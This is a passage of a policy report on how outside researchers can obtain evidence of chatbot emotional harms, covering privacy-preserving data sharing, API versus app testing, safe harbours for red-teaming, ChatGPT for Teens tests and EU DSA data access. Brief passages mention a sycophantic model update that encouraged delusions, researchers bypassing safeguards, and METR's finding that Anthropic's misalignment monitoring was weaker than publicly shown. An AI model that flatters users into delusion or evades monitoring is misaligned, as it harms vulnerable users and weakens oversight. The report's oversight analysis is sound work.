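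A chat history usually reveals far more than one interview about work. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages donated by ChatGPT users. The researchers removed the messages in which people described their own age, gender, religion or ethnicity, then asked a model to guess these users' country and gender. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country and 0.76 for gender, though it misclassified half of the women as men. Knowing someone's country is far from enough to identify them, but each correct guess narrows down who they could be.

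Researchers could disguise the details instead of deleting them. Wen and Li found that replacing true facts with plausible false ones halved the models' average accuracy. Changing the facts might be acceptable in a study of how accountants write emails, but in a study of delusions the odd details are often the evidence. Chats also describe partners, parents and friends who never agreed to be included. It is therefore safer to assume that somebody could identify the users, and to control who sees the conversations and what they can take away.

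### Seven ways to share

| Design | Who holds the data | Who approves a study | What could leak | What it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published totals | The company | The company | Very little, unless a group is tiny | How common a problem is |
| Automatic summaries | The company | The company | Unusual details that survive in a summary | What people talk about |
| Secure room | The company or a trusted host | A review committee | Anything researchers manage to copy out | How conversations develop |
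| Query system | Each company | A central body, perhaps with the company's consent | Small counts, and differences between counts | Rates, trends and comparisons between companies |
| Consented cohort | An independent body | Its access committee | Chats linked to health records | Whether heavy use or illness came first |
| Data donation | A university | An ethics board | Whole chat histories, if storage fails | Long-term use among volunteers |
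| Adverse-event repository | A regulator or independent body | Its access committee | Recognisable details of rare cases | New kinds of harm and early warning signs |

Companies already publish usage totals, and Anthropic's Clio produces automatic summaries. Both protect users well, but outsiders have to accept the company's categories. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, OpenAI staff and academics (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorted messages into 24 topics. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in an independent paper with the same main title, point out that one of OpenAI's broad groups, "Practical Guidance", does not separate questions about symptoms from questions about religious practice. Readers who have only the totals cannot split the group themselves.

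### Secure rooms, and how data escaped from one

In a secure room, approved researchers log in to a computer that someone else controls, where they can analyse individual records but may take away only their results. British data services judge such arrangements by the "Five Safes", which cover the people, the project, the setting, the data and the outputs. The Office for National Statistics developed the framework, and the UK government has now built its guidance on genomic data around it, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations*.

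UK Biobank, a charity that holds health data on half a million volunteers, did not check the files that researchers downloaded from its platform, and in April 2026 it learned that three listings on a Chinese shopping site were offering its participants' data for sale. UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) explains that most researchers had been able to use the data only on that platform since mid-2024. The rules allowed them to download results but not records on individuals. In two of the three cases, a person who was not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's account.

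UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data, which did not include names or addresses. It banned the institutions and closed the platform to everyone. UK Biobank's *UKB-RAP*, a notice to researchers, set out a phased reopening from September, at first with no downloads. Staff would then check a limited number of results by hand until an automatic system was ready in early 2027. In November, Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that UK Biobank would also vet researchers and their institutions more strictly and look more actively for violations.

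Chat logs would be harder to protect than these data. UK Biobank does not give researchers the free text in clinical notes because it could identify someone, and a chat log is almost all free text. A secure room for chats would have to block copying from the start and check every file before it leaves. It would also need rules for quoting chats. In their study of donated chats, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paraphrased examples and removed exact ages, drug names and places.

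In a stricter kind of room, often called a clean room, researchers see no individual records. Chatterji and colleagues used one to compare what people with different jobs and education asked ChatGPT. An outside company supplied the employment data for about 130,000 users. Six of the paper's authors and then the outside company had to approve each analysis, and the company released no figures for groups of fewer than 100 users.

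This worked well for occupations but would work poorly for rare harms. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. At that rate, about 91 of those 130,000 users would show such signs, too few for the room to release the number. Researchers would need more users or a longer period, and more still to break the result down by age or model version.

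### Sending the question to the data

In the US drug regulator's Sentinel System, insurers and health organisations keep their own data in a common format instead of pooling their records. When the regulator has a question, such as how many people who took a certain drug later had a stroke, a central team sends every organisation the same computer program. Each runs it on its own machines and sends back the answer, usually as totals. According to the Sentinel Initiative's *Principles & Policies*, the organisations share information on individuals only when a question specifically requires it, and then without names or other direct identifiers.

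In a version for chatbots, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could receive the same question on the same day. Their answers would give the public the first comparable figures on how many users of each product show signs of distress, without requiring any company to share conversations.

Two features of Sentinel would need to change for chatbots. Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Protects Privacy & Security* says that each organisation can choose whether to return its results. That is tolerable for insurers answering questions about other companies' drugs, but an AI company would be answering questions about its own product, and the company with the worst result would have the strongest reason to withhold it. The central team should at least publish a list of refusals. Sentinel also usually passes on results without naming the organisation they came from, but much of the value of chatbot results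 would depend on knowing which company they came from.

The common format would take more work. Sentinel relies on codes for diagnoses and drugs that were standard in medicine long before Sentinel existed. No such standard exists for delusional messages or for chatbot replies that encourage them. The 28 codes and free software that Moore and colleagues released with their study of 19 users could be a starting point. If every company ran the same classifier, their results would at least share the same definitions. People would still have to check a sample from each company's data, because the classifier may make different mistakes on different products.

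### How noise protects a count

Comparing totals can reveal private information about individuals. Suppose a system reports that six users in a small town showed signs of psychosis last month, and that five of them were under 70. Anyone who knows that only one person aged 70 or older in the town uses the chatbot can infer that this person showed signs of psychosis.

Differential privacy protects users by adding random noise to each answer computed from their data, so that including or leaving out any one person barely changes the chance of getting a particular result. The privacy setting, ε (epsilon), limits that change to a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.65 when ε is 0.5. Smaller values of ε give more privacy and require more noise.

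Suppose researchers ask how many users showed signs of delusion, and each person can add at most one to the count. The usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away on both sides. Its spread is:

scale = 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2

standard deviation = √2 × 2 ≈ 2.8

The noise will be no larger than 6 in about 95% of cases. A true count of 1,500 will therefore almost always be published as a number between 1,494 and 1,506, which is too small a difference to change any sensible decision. But if the true count is 6, the published one could easily be anything from 0 to 12, so a reader could not tell whether the problem had disappeared or doubled.

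Limiting each person to one contribution keeps the noise small. If researchers counted conversations instead, and one user could add up to 50, the noise would have to be 50 times larger, with a standard deviation of about 141. Heavy users are often the people of most interest, so it is usually better to count people than conversations.

Repeated questions weaken the protection. Someone who asked the same question 100 times, with fresh noise each time, could average the answers and reduce the standard deviation from 2.8 to about 0.28, which is enough to reveal the true count. A system therefore has to give each dataset a total privacy allowance, and every query uses up part of it. If the allowance is 0.5 and researchers divide it equally among 20 queries, each gets 0.025 and the standard deviation rises to about 57. That much noise would still be acceptable for a count of 1,500 but not for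 a count of 60.

An outside committee should decide who may use the allowance. A company that controlled it could use it up on questions about homework and recipes, then truthfully tell a researcher studying suicide that none was left.

### Cohorts and donated chats

A consented cohort is a group of people who agree to let researchers follow them for years. UK Biobank has long used this model for health research, though it has had troubles recently, and approved researchers around the world have used its data. Members of a chatbot cohort could share their chats, answer regular questionnaires and allow access to their medical records. Researchers could then see whether someone's sleep problems began before or after their late-night chatbot use, which company logs can't show.

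The main difficulty is the size of the cohort needed. In a cohort as large as UK Biobank, about 350 people would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week if OpenAI's estimate applied to them. In a more affordable cohort of 20,000, about 14 would. The true numbers would probably be lower, since people who believe that someone is watching them are unlikely to sign up for a study that involves reading their messages.

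Data donation is quicker to set up because it can use existing chat histories. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to export their ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations spanning more than three years. A program in each person's browser removed names and contact details before anything reached the researchers. They published labels for every conversation, such as its topic and month, but not the text. Academics can apply to see some of the text under an agreement that forbids them to identify anyone.

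The export also records which model answered, but a name like GPT-4o can cover several versions, so researchers would have to use the dates to tell them apart. The sample is less satisfactory, because the donors did small paid tasks online, two thirds were men, and the median user had only 60 conversations. The classifier for messages in which people express themselves was also unreliable. When the researchers checked by hand, only 35% of the messages it had given that label belonged there. They could check because they had the text, which is a considerable advantage over working from a company's totals.

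Donors can also go through a commercial intermediary. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories that people had chosen to share, for payment, through the company Measure Protocol. Alternatively, a browser extension can record new conversations as they happen. This can capture chats that the user later deletes, but it will usually miss anything said in a phone app. The extension also needs permission to read very private pages, which makes it an attractive target for hackers.

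Most of these arrangements miss teenagers. Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who said they were under 18, and a cohort or donation study would normally need a parent's consent. Teenagers who have told a chatbot something they cannot tell their parents are unlikely to ask for that consent. Query systems are more promising because researchers could count distressed teenagers without seeing who they are.

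### A shared record of serious cases

Moore and colleagues recommend that companies send anonymised reports of harm to secure repositories that independent researchers and health authorities can use. They also want companies to include borderline cases, in which a user's behaviour was worrying but nobody reported any harm. Researchers could then compare people who seemed to be heading for a crisis but recovered with people who did not recover.

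A useful report would include the model version, the features in use, the relevant part of the conversation and whatever the company knows about what happened next. Families and doctors should be able to add reports too. The repository could then link a few similar cases that different companies had each dismissed as a one-off.

Case reports from companies, like the reports that the Human Line Project collected, could not show how common such cases are. A company might also report more cases only because its safety team was more conscientious. The rules would therefore have to define what every company must report, and a query system would have to supply the rates at which these cases occur.

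### Checking that the data are complete

Researchers who receive data from a company have to trust that nothing is missing. The first data that Facebook shared with academics was incomplete, apparently by accident, but a company could also leave data out deliberately and make the gap harder to detect.

Researchers sometimes leave out data deliberately and say so. Besides minors, Chatterji and colleagues excluded deleted conversations, banned or deactivated accounts, people who had not logged in, and anyone who had refused to let OpenAI train its models on their messages. These exclusions are reasonable for a paper about work and daily life, but they could seriously distort a study of harm, because a company may have banned the users who threatened someone, and people may delete the conversations they are most ashamed of. Companies should state how many users and conversations each exclusion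 removes.

To find undeclared gaps, an auditor can draw records at random and ask the company to show that each is in the data. If 1% of the records are missing, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

An auditor checking whether a company has removed conversations from a file must draw the sample from another source, such as the live system or the billing records. A sample drawn from the file itself would not include the removed conversations.

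Donated chats provide an outside list for checking whether a company's data is complete. With the donors' permission, an auditor could look for their conversations in that data. If 1% of conversations were missing at random, an auditor with a collection the size of Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's would find about 2,000 missing. The auditor could also check whether the missing conversations had anything in common, such as talk of suicide. This method would not catch chats that users had deleted, because those would probably be missing from both the donations and the company's data.

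Comparing totals is a cruder test. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used OpenAI's and Anthropic's published categories so that their results could be compared with the companies' figures. A large difference might only mean that the users were different, but it would give researchers a specific question to investigate.

Audit trails can show whether a company has changed its records. Each day, the company could compute a digital fingerprint of its new records, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one letter, and deposit it with an outside body. If the company later edited an embarrassing conversation, the fingerprints would no longer match. This method cannot detect a record that the company left out from the start, so it works best with random sampling. The trail should also list every query and who ran it, which would have helped UK Biobank notice an unregistered user sooner.

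### What companies can object

The most serious objection is that users were promised privacy. Someone who told a chatbot about an affair did not expect a researcher to read it, even in a secure room. This is a good argument against sharing conversations without permission, but it doesn't apply to people who volunteer, and it is only a weak argument against sharing counts. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), a survey of users, found that their views on sharing chats depended mainly on the terms, such as consent and anonymity. Companies could ask for permission through a setting that lets people offer their chats to approved researchers, which would cost little to add. OpenAI's contractors already read some conversations to improve its products.

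Companies can also object that the data contain trade secrets. Outsiders could learn how many people use a new feature, or deduce the hidden instructions that shape a chatbot's replies. A short review before publication could address most of these concerns if it were limited to a written list of such secrets, which should not include the rate at which a product's users become delusional. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) used commercially sensitive business records in this kind of research, securely linking totals of ChatGPT use at public companies to those companies' financial results.

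The companies have a strong case for worrying about security after what happened at UK Biobank. Every new copy of the data can be stolen, and a university may guard it less well than OpenAI would. This is a reason to prefer query systems, which create no new copy, and to reserve secure rooms for the questions that need them. It is a weak reason to share nothing, because the companies' own stores of conversations are already a target.

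Sharing data this way takes money and staff time, but the amounts are modest for firms of this size. UK Biobank warns that checking researchers' files by hand takes a lot of staff time, and when it closed its platform, the delays led it to extend every project by six months. Small chatbot companies might struggle to meet the same requirements, so a sensible scheme would start with the largest companies. Paying 20,000 cohort members $100 each would cost $2 million a year, less than half of what OpenAI has promised for research on teenagers, though staff and secure computers would cost extra.

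### One question, two designs

Moore and colleagues could not tell from their 19 users whether long conversations make delusions worse. Researchers would study that question very differently with a query system than with a consented cohort.

With a query system, researchers would write down exactly what to count. They might select adults who had shown no sign of delusion for four weeks, then compare those who went on to have a conversation of more than 200 messages with those who stayed below 50. Each company would count how many people in each group showed signs of delusion over the following four weeks. If each group contained a million people and the counts were 1,500 and 500, the noise from differential privacy would be far too small to explain the gap.

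The gap between heavy and light users could still be misleading. The classifier should examine the same number of messages from everyone, because otherwise heavy users would collect more false flags. Someone who is becoming ill may also sleep less and chat more before saying anything that sounds delusional, so the illness could be causing the heavy use. Researchers could therefore ask for the results of any randomised test of break reminders. If the people who got reminders had shorter conversations and fewer of them developed signs of delusion, long conversations would be a likely cause.

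The cohort would provide far fewer cases but much more detail about each. Its members might answer questions every month about sleep and unusual beliefs, and a psychiatrist could interview anyone whose answers changed sharply. Researchers could read that person's conversations from the preceding weeks to see whether the user or the chatbot had introduced an unusual belief. They would need a plan for responding if they found someone in danger, and members would have to agree in advance that a clinician might call them. Because only about 14 members a week would show signs of psychosis or mania, the study would have to concentrate on milder changes, such as growing suspicion of friends.

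Running the query first would make sense, because it is cheaper and could be finished in weeks. If the two groups hardly differed, researchers might do better to spend the cohort study's budget on another question. If the groups differed threefold, the cohort study could help show how much of the difference was due to people who had already stopped sleeping.

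## Access to models and protection for outside testers

Usage data show what chatbots have already told people. To find out what a chatbot would tell a 13-year-old who has stopped eating, researchers usually have to pose as that child. Such research depends on how much of the chatbot they can access, and on whether they can publish their findings without losing their accounts or facing legal action.

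### Testing the model is not testing the product

Many large tests use the API, the developer interface that lets programs query a model. A short program can send the same message a thousand times and save every reply. But the API may include none of what the company adds in the app, such as hidden instructions, memory of earlier chats, age settings, filters that block some replies, and break reminders.

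The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), an assessment by a branch of Common Sense Media, describes the product as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI turns on for teenagers' accounts. Someone who tested the underlying model through the API would not learn whether any of them work.

A year earlier, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had used the API to produce the main statistic in *Fake friend*, its report on ChatGPT and teenagers. Its researchers wrote prompts for three imaginary 13-year-olds, as Vilcarino (2025) describes in *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis*. They repeatedly sent prompts to the API and judged 638 of 1,200 replies (53%) harmful. This is good evidence of the model's output, but weaker evidence of what a child using the app would have read.

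The same problem came up before the November 2026 American midterm elections. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) announced the results of a nonprofit's test of seven chatbots and search tools. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in ten of ChatGPT's.

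Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the nonprofit had done part of its research through an API. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's reporting, the nonprofit said it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar. But it had made that comparison internally, and Anthropic said only that safeguards "may" have been missing, so readers had little evidence for judging either claim.

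Either side could have settled the matter easily by putting the same questions to the API and the app on the same day and publishing the answers. If the API was wrong a third of the time and the app a fifth of the time, about 170 answers from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the nonprofit had already collected more than 150,000 answers.

Companies have made this objection before, and it was partly right. In 2024, Meta called an election test by the news site Proof News "meaningless" because the journalists had used APIs, as *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports. The journalists then put six questions to the consumer chatbots. Through the API, GPT-4 had wrongly said that voters in Texas could wear a MAGA hat to the polls. The free version of ChatGPT, which ran on an older model, got this right. But ChatGPT and Claude still failed to send people to the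 voting websites their makers had promised to recommend, according to *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*. The second test shows that API and consumer chatbot answers differ, but it is weak evidence of how much, because it used only six questions and the companies had already seen them.

The app could be more or less likely than the API to cause emotional harm. Its filters may block a harmful reply that the API would return, but its memory may let the chatbot build on a delusion the user expressed last week. Researchers who use the API should repeat at least a sample of their conversations in the app.

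### What each kind of access reveals

| Access | What researchers can learn about emotional harm | What they still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | How the app treats a user over days or weeks | Which model version or safeguard produced a reply |
| API | How often a model gives a harmful reply, over thousands of conversations | Whether the app would have given it |
| Past versions | Whether newer models are safer, and whether old findings hold up | How the old app behaved, unless the company kept its settings |
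| Hidden instructions and safety settings | Which part of the product causes or prevents a bad reply | How users react |
| Internal workings | Whether changing one trait, such as warmth, changes the replies | How users react, without a separate trial |
| Controlled comparisons among users | Whether a feature makes people lonelier or more dependent | Effects on people who would not take part |

Testing through ordinary accounts is slow but can reveal faults that quick tests miss. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) found that chatbots often replied suitably to clear mental health prompts in short exchanges, but that their safeguards weakened in longer ones, so a tester who sent only one message per chat would have rated them much higher.

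Companies could easily publish their chatbots' hidden instructions. Anthropic has published the main instructions for its Claude app since 2024, so a researcher can paste them into the API and imitate the product more closely. These instructions matter because a company can use them to change a chatbot's behaviour without changing the model. Anthropic told NPR that it had recently updated Claude's default instructions to improve its replies to people who ask for voting advice. Researchers who recorded only the model's name would miss such a change. Filters are harder to publish because the details could help people evade them, but a company could let approved researchers switch them on and off.

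Outside researchers less often get access to a model's internal workings. Kirk and colleagues could make a chatbot warmer or colder in precise steps only because Meta had released Llama 3.1's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Outsiders can't do this with ChatGPT. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors who can only send messages and read replies will miss faults they could find by examining the model itself.

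That is probably true, but controlled comparisons among users would be more valuable for studying emotional harm. A company could let academics choose a feature, such as memory, and switch it off for a random half of the users who agree to take part. Researchers could then measure whether those users see more of their friends, which they can't learn from access to the model alone.

### Why withdrawn versions matter

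Suppose one team finds that a chatbot encourages delusions in 30% of test conversations. A year later, another team writes its own test and finds a rate of 10% in the current version. The chatbot may have improved, or the new test may be easier. If the second team can also run its test on the old version, a result near 30% would suggest that the chatbot improved, and a result near 10% would suggest that the test is easier. If the company has removed the old version, the team can't use this comparison to tell which explanation is right.

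Much of the evidence on delusions has this problem, because it comes from GPT-4o users. The most important version may be the sycophantic update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew within days. Academics studying its effects on people have to rely on saved chats and OpenAI's account, or build an imitation.

Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This makes later research possible but does not by itself let outsiders run the models. A useful archive would also keep each version's hidden instructions and filters, because the weights alone would reproduce the model but not the product. Keeping every old model running all year would be expensive, so a company could offer each one to approved researchers for a few weeks at a time.

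### Rules, bans, costs and pretending to be in crisis

Anthropic's usage policy forbids people to bypass Claude's safeguards to produce harmful content without the company's permission. Such rules are reasonable protection against criminals, but they also apply to a psychologist testing how easily a suicidal teenager could bypass the safeguards. Testers of age settings normally have to give a false birth date, which is another reason for a company to close their accounts.

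Some companies have banned people who embarrassed them. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator would reproduce stills from films, and banned him again when he opened a new account. A ban could be especially damaging to research on emotional reliance, because the researcher might lose months of chats and the memory the chatbot had built from them.

Researchers who collect data from a website face similar risks. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, New York University researchers who were studying political advertising. In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over research that included data from X. A judge dismissed the case the next year, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its criticism. Even so, a small university team might drop a project rather than risk a year in court.

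McCoy also worked on Kieserman, Mai and colleagues' *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), which collected descriptions of 5.76 million characters on Character.AI, a site where users design chatbots for one another. The team started from a site map listing many of the characters. Character.AI has since discontinued the map, so another team could not repeat the study in the same way.

Cost is a further obstacle, particularly for the long conversations in which harm tends to build up. With each new message, the model normally has to read the whole conversation again. If every exchange adds 300 words, the total that the model reads over 10 exchanges is:

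300 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 16,500 words

Over 100 exchanges it is:

300 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 1,515,000 words

A conversation ten times as long therefore requires about 92 times as much reading. Companies often charge less for text the model has just read, which reduces the difference in cost but does not remove it.

Posing as a suicidal teenager is also ethically awkward, even though the chatbot is not a person. OpenAI has said that trained staff review possible emergencies before it alerts parents, so a fake crisis may take up time that a real child needs. Testers also have to spend hours writing and reading distressing messages. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a modest test of a product that millions of teenagers use. A company could avoid most of the demand on its staff by giving researchers marked test accounts, whose messages would go through the same automatic checks but never be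 sent to staff for review. It would then have to ensure that the chatbot didn't treat those accounts differently.

### Safe harbours and flaw reports

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits and account bans. Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for two such promises in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults.) The legal promise was not to sue researchers who followed a company's published rules, such as protecting users' privacy and reporting dangerous faults before publishing them. The technical promise was not to suspend their accounts for such work.

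The technical promise is harder to keep, because a company can't easily distinguish a researcher from a criminal who claims to be one. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet applicants, so that companies would not choose their own critics. They also wanted companies to explain suspensions and offer an independent appeal.

In 2025, Longpre and another group of colleagues followed this with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a proposal for reporting flaws in AI. In software security, people who find a weakness know how to report it, and companies often pay them. The proposal includes a standard report form for AI, company programmes that accept reports of more than security flaws, and a central body that passes each report to every company whose product may have the same fault.

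Such a body might have helped Kieserman and colleagues, who found a Character.AI chatbot described as a paedophile and reported it to the company. The chatbot was still there several months later. But many emotional harms would not fit easily into a report about a single fault. A chatbot's clinging reply to a goodbye proves little on its own, but is a serious finding when it happens in 37% of goodbyes. A useful form would therefore need to include the number of test runs, the type of account, and the length of the conversations.

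Governments and companies have adopted parts of these proposals:

- Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. This does not stop a company from suing, and studies of loneliness are not security research.
- In October 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended against an exemption for people who bypass digital locks to test AI for bias and similar faults. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms, not from copyright law.
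- The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the most generous. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise some outside evaluators free access and agree not to retaliate against them if they follow certain rules. A company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. The chapter deals with severe risks such as weapons and large-scale manipulation, so a study of emotional reliance might not qualify.
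- In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe-harbour promise for AI research that its clients can adopt.

Since 2024, Anthropic has paid outsiders to find ways around its safeguards, but mostly the ones meant to keep its models from helping with weapons and similar dangers. No large chatbot company appears to have clearly promised to protect a psychologist who poses as a lonely teenager for three months to test a chatbot.

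### Free use and access for scrutiny

In July 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, which was to start with 10,000 participants that summer, according to Campbell (2026), *OpenAI will provide free AI models to select researchers*. An older OpenAI programme gives researchers up to $1,000 of API credit, and Anthropic gives API credit for safety research.

These offers reduce costs and may allow a doctoral student with no budget to run a study. But scrutiny requires things that money can't buy, such as withdrawn versions, control over safety settings, and a promise that the company won't close the account. A chemist who uses a free account to write code benefits from it but has no more access to evidence about ChatGPT than any subscriber. Free use may even make some academics more cautious, if they come to depend on an account that the company can take away.

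Companies can benefit from giving outside testers more access. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* reports that the German nonprofit's tests led to substantially better safeguards against election misinformation in Microsoft's Copilot, but that a lack of data greatly limited its work on other chatbots.

### Common Sense Media's tests of ChatGPT for Teens

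Common Sense Media's testers had only ordinary accounts. They tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and August 2026, before OpenAI launched the teen version, and repeated the tests afterwards, sending more than 4,000 prompts in all. Three child psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 different mental health prompts should be answered with a crisis resource, such as a hotline. The table shows how ChatGPT responded to those 201.

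| Reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The fall in replies that named a hotline came mostly from a few topics. On depression, the share dropped from 63% to 3%, while on drugs and alcohol it rose from 4% to 58%. The fall from 77% to 74% is only about six replies and could easily be chance. The Youth AI Safety Institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not explain the differences. To separate the effects of the model and the settings, testers would have needed to run the old and new models with the teen settings both on and off,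 which ordinary accounts don't allow.

After launch, ChatGPT gave no resource in about a quarter of the cases in which psychiatrists thought it should, which is a serious failing whether or not it had been better in July. The reviewers also found much of the advice clinically sound. ChatGPT consistently refused explicit sexual roleplay and generally did not provide methods of self-harm.

Testers could have found some of the faults only by using ordinary accounts. In one conversation, a tester posing as a teenager described not sleeping for four days and hearing voices. ChatGPT interrupted to ask which of two replies the user preferred, for a test of a new version. In another case, testers sent about 1,000 prompts over a week from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teen version, even when the testers said they were 13.

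The finding about parental alerts is less secure. Testers linked more than a dozen new accounts to parents' accounts and talked openly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, but no alert arrived. Before publication, OpenAI told them that alerts work only after accounts have been linked for about three hours, and it then added this to its help page. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less time. The institute stood by its view that alerts depend on weeks of worrying chats, because older accounts had produced four alerts. But both alerts after the launch came from a single account, which had also been in use for longer and was paid, while the new accounts were free. The institute could strengthen its case by publishing how long each account had been linked.

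OpenAI also said publicly that the tests did not reflect how its teen safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Media Rates ChatGPT for Teens an "Unacceptable Risk"* (2026). That may be partly true of the alerts, but it's a poor explanation for the missing hotlines. Parents could not have known about the three-hour delay until the testers encountered it. OpenAI could publish what triggers an alert and how quickly it is sent, as the Youth AI Safety Institute recommends. Common Sense Media also has a possible conflict of interest, because some of the institute's money comes from makers of the products it tests, as its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) discloses.

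### What METR saw and the public did not

The evaluator METR had almost the opposite kind of access when it reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. It saw confidential company material but ran no tests of its own for the review. The review was about misalignment (the danger that an AI system will pursue aims its makers did not intend) rather than emotional harm, but it shows what can happen when an outsider reads evidence that a company keeps from the public.

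Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much.

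Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic removed nothing. They say they made only minor changes after its comments and kept all their conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for letting such a critical review appear. But a veto weakens the reviews a company allows, because readers can't know whether it has blocked others.

The terms have since improved. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). According to the headline of this Japanese news report, Anthropic has no veto over what they publish. Anthropic could still remove confidential information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November,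 but METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on what was missing.

That right is valuable because readers learn how much they are taking on trust, but it does not let them check the judgement itself. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements, and that companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that an auditor could verify.

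Emotional harm may be easier to audit in this way than misalignment, because a company can make more specific claims about it. A reviewer with METR's access could read samples of the conversations that OpenAI's classifiers did and did not flag, then publish the error rates without quoting any users. The reviewer could also check what triggered Common Sense Media's four alerts and why the new accounts produced none.

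## Laws and court cases that force companies to share evidence

METR could read Anthropic's internal evidence because Anthropic allowed it. A company that expects an awkward result can refuse access unless a regulator or judge has the power to require it. The European Union has gone furthest in giving researchers a legal right to company data, through the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services. In August 2026 the EU added ChatGPT to the services that must follow the DSA's strictest rules, but it is unclear how much of ChatGPT those rules cover.

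### Who can ask for data

Article 40 of the DSA applies only to services that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated as "very large". To qualify, a service must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explains that the article creates two separate rights.

Article 40(12) lets researchers ask a company directly for public data on its service, such as posts. They don't need a regulator's approval or a university position, so nonprofits can use this right too. Article 40(4) lets "vetted researchers" request data that isn't public, but a national regulator must first approve them and their project.

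To become vetted researchers, applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They must also explain why and for how long they need the data, and promise to publish their results free of charge. That last condition is stricter than the terms of OpenAI's grants for research on teenagers. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, points out that applicants can live outside the EU, but they must study risks inside it.

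The research must be about a "systemic risk" or a company's efforts to reduce one. The official list of these risks includes harm to minors and serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental wellbeing, so a study of emotional reliance or delusions should qualify.

### From application to data

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act, fills in the procedure. It took effect on 29 October 2025, and the process has five steps:

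1. Researchers apply through an online portal, either to the regulator in their own country or to the one where the company has its EU base. The regulator in the company's country makes the decision in both cases.
2. That regulator has 80 working days to approve the application or explain why it can't. It can take longer if it gives reasons.
3. If it approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request" that specifies the data, the deadline and the form of access. It also publishes a summary on the portal.
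4. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, on one of two grounds. It can say that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing them would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. The regulator rules on the objection within 15 days, according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, a law firm's copy of the article.
5. A company that still disagrees has five working days to ask for mediation, which it must pay for. The two sides then have 20 working days to choose a mediator and start, and up to 40 more to reach an agreement. The regulator can decline to take part, and if mediation fails, its decision stands.

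If everyone used all the time allowed, the working days would add up to:

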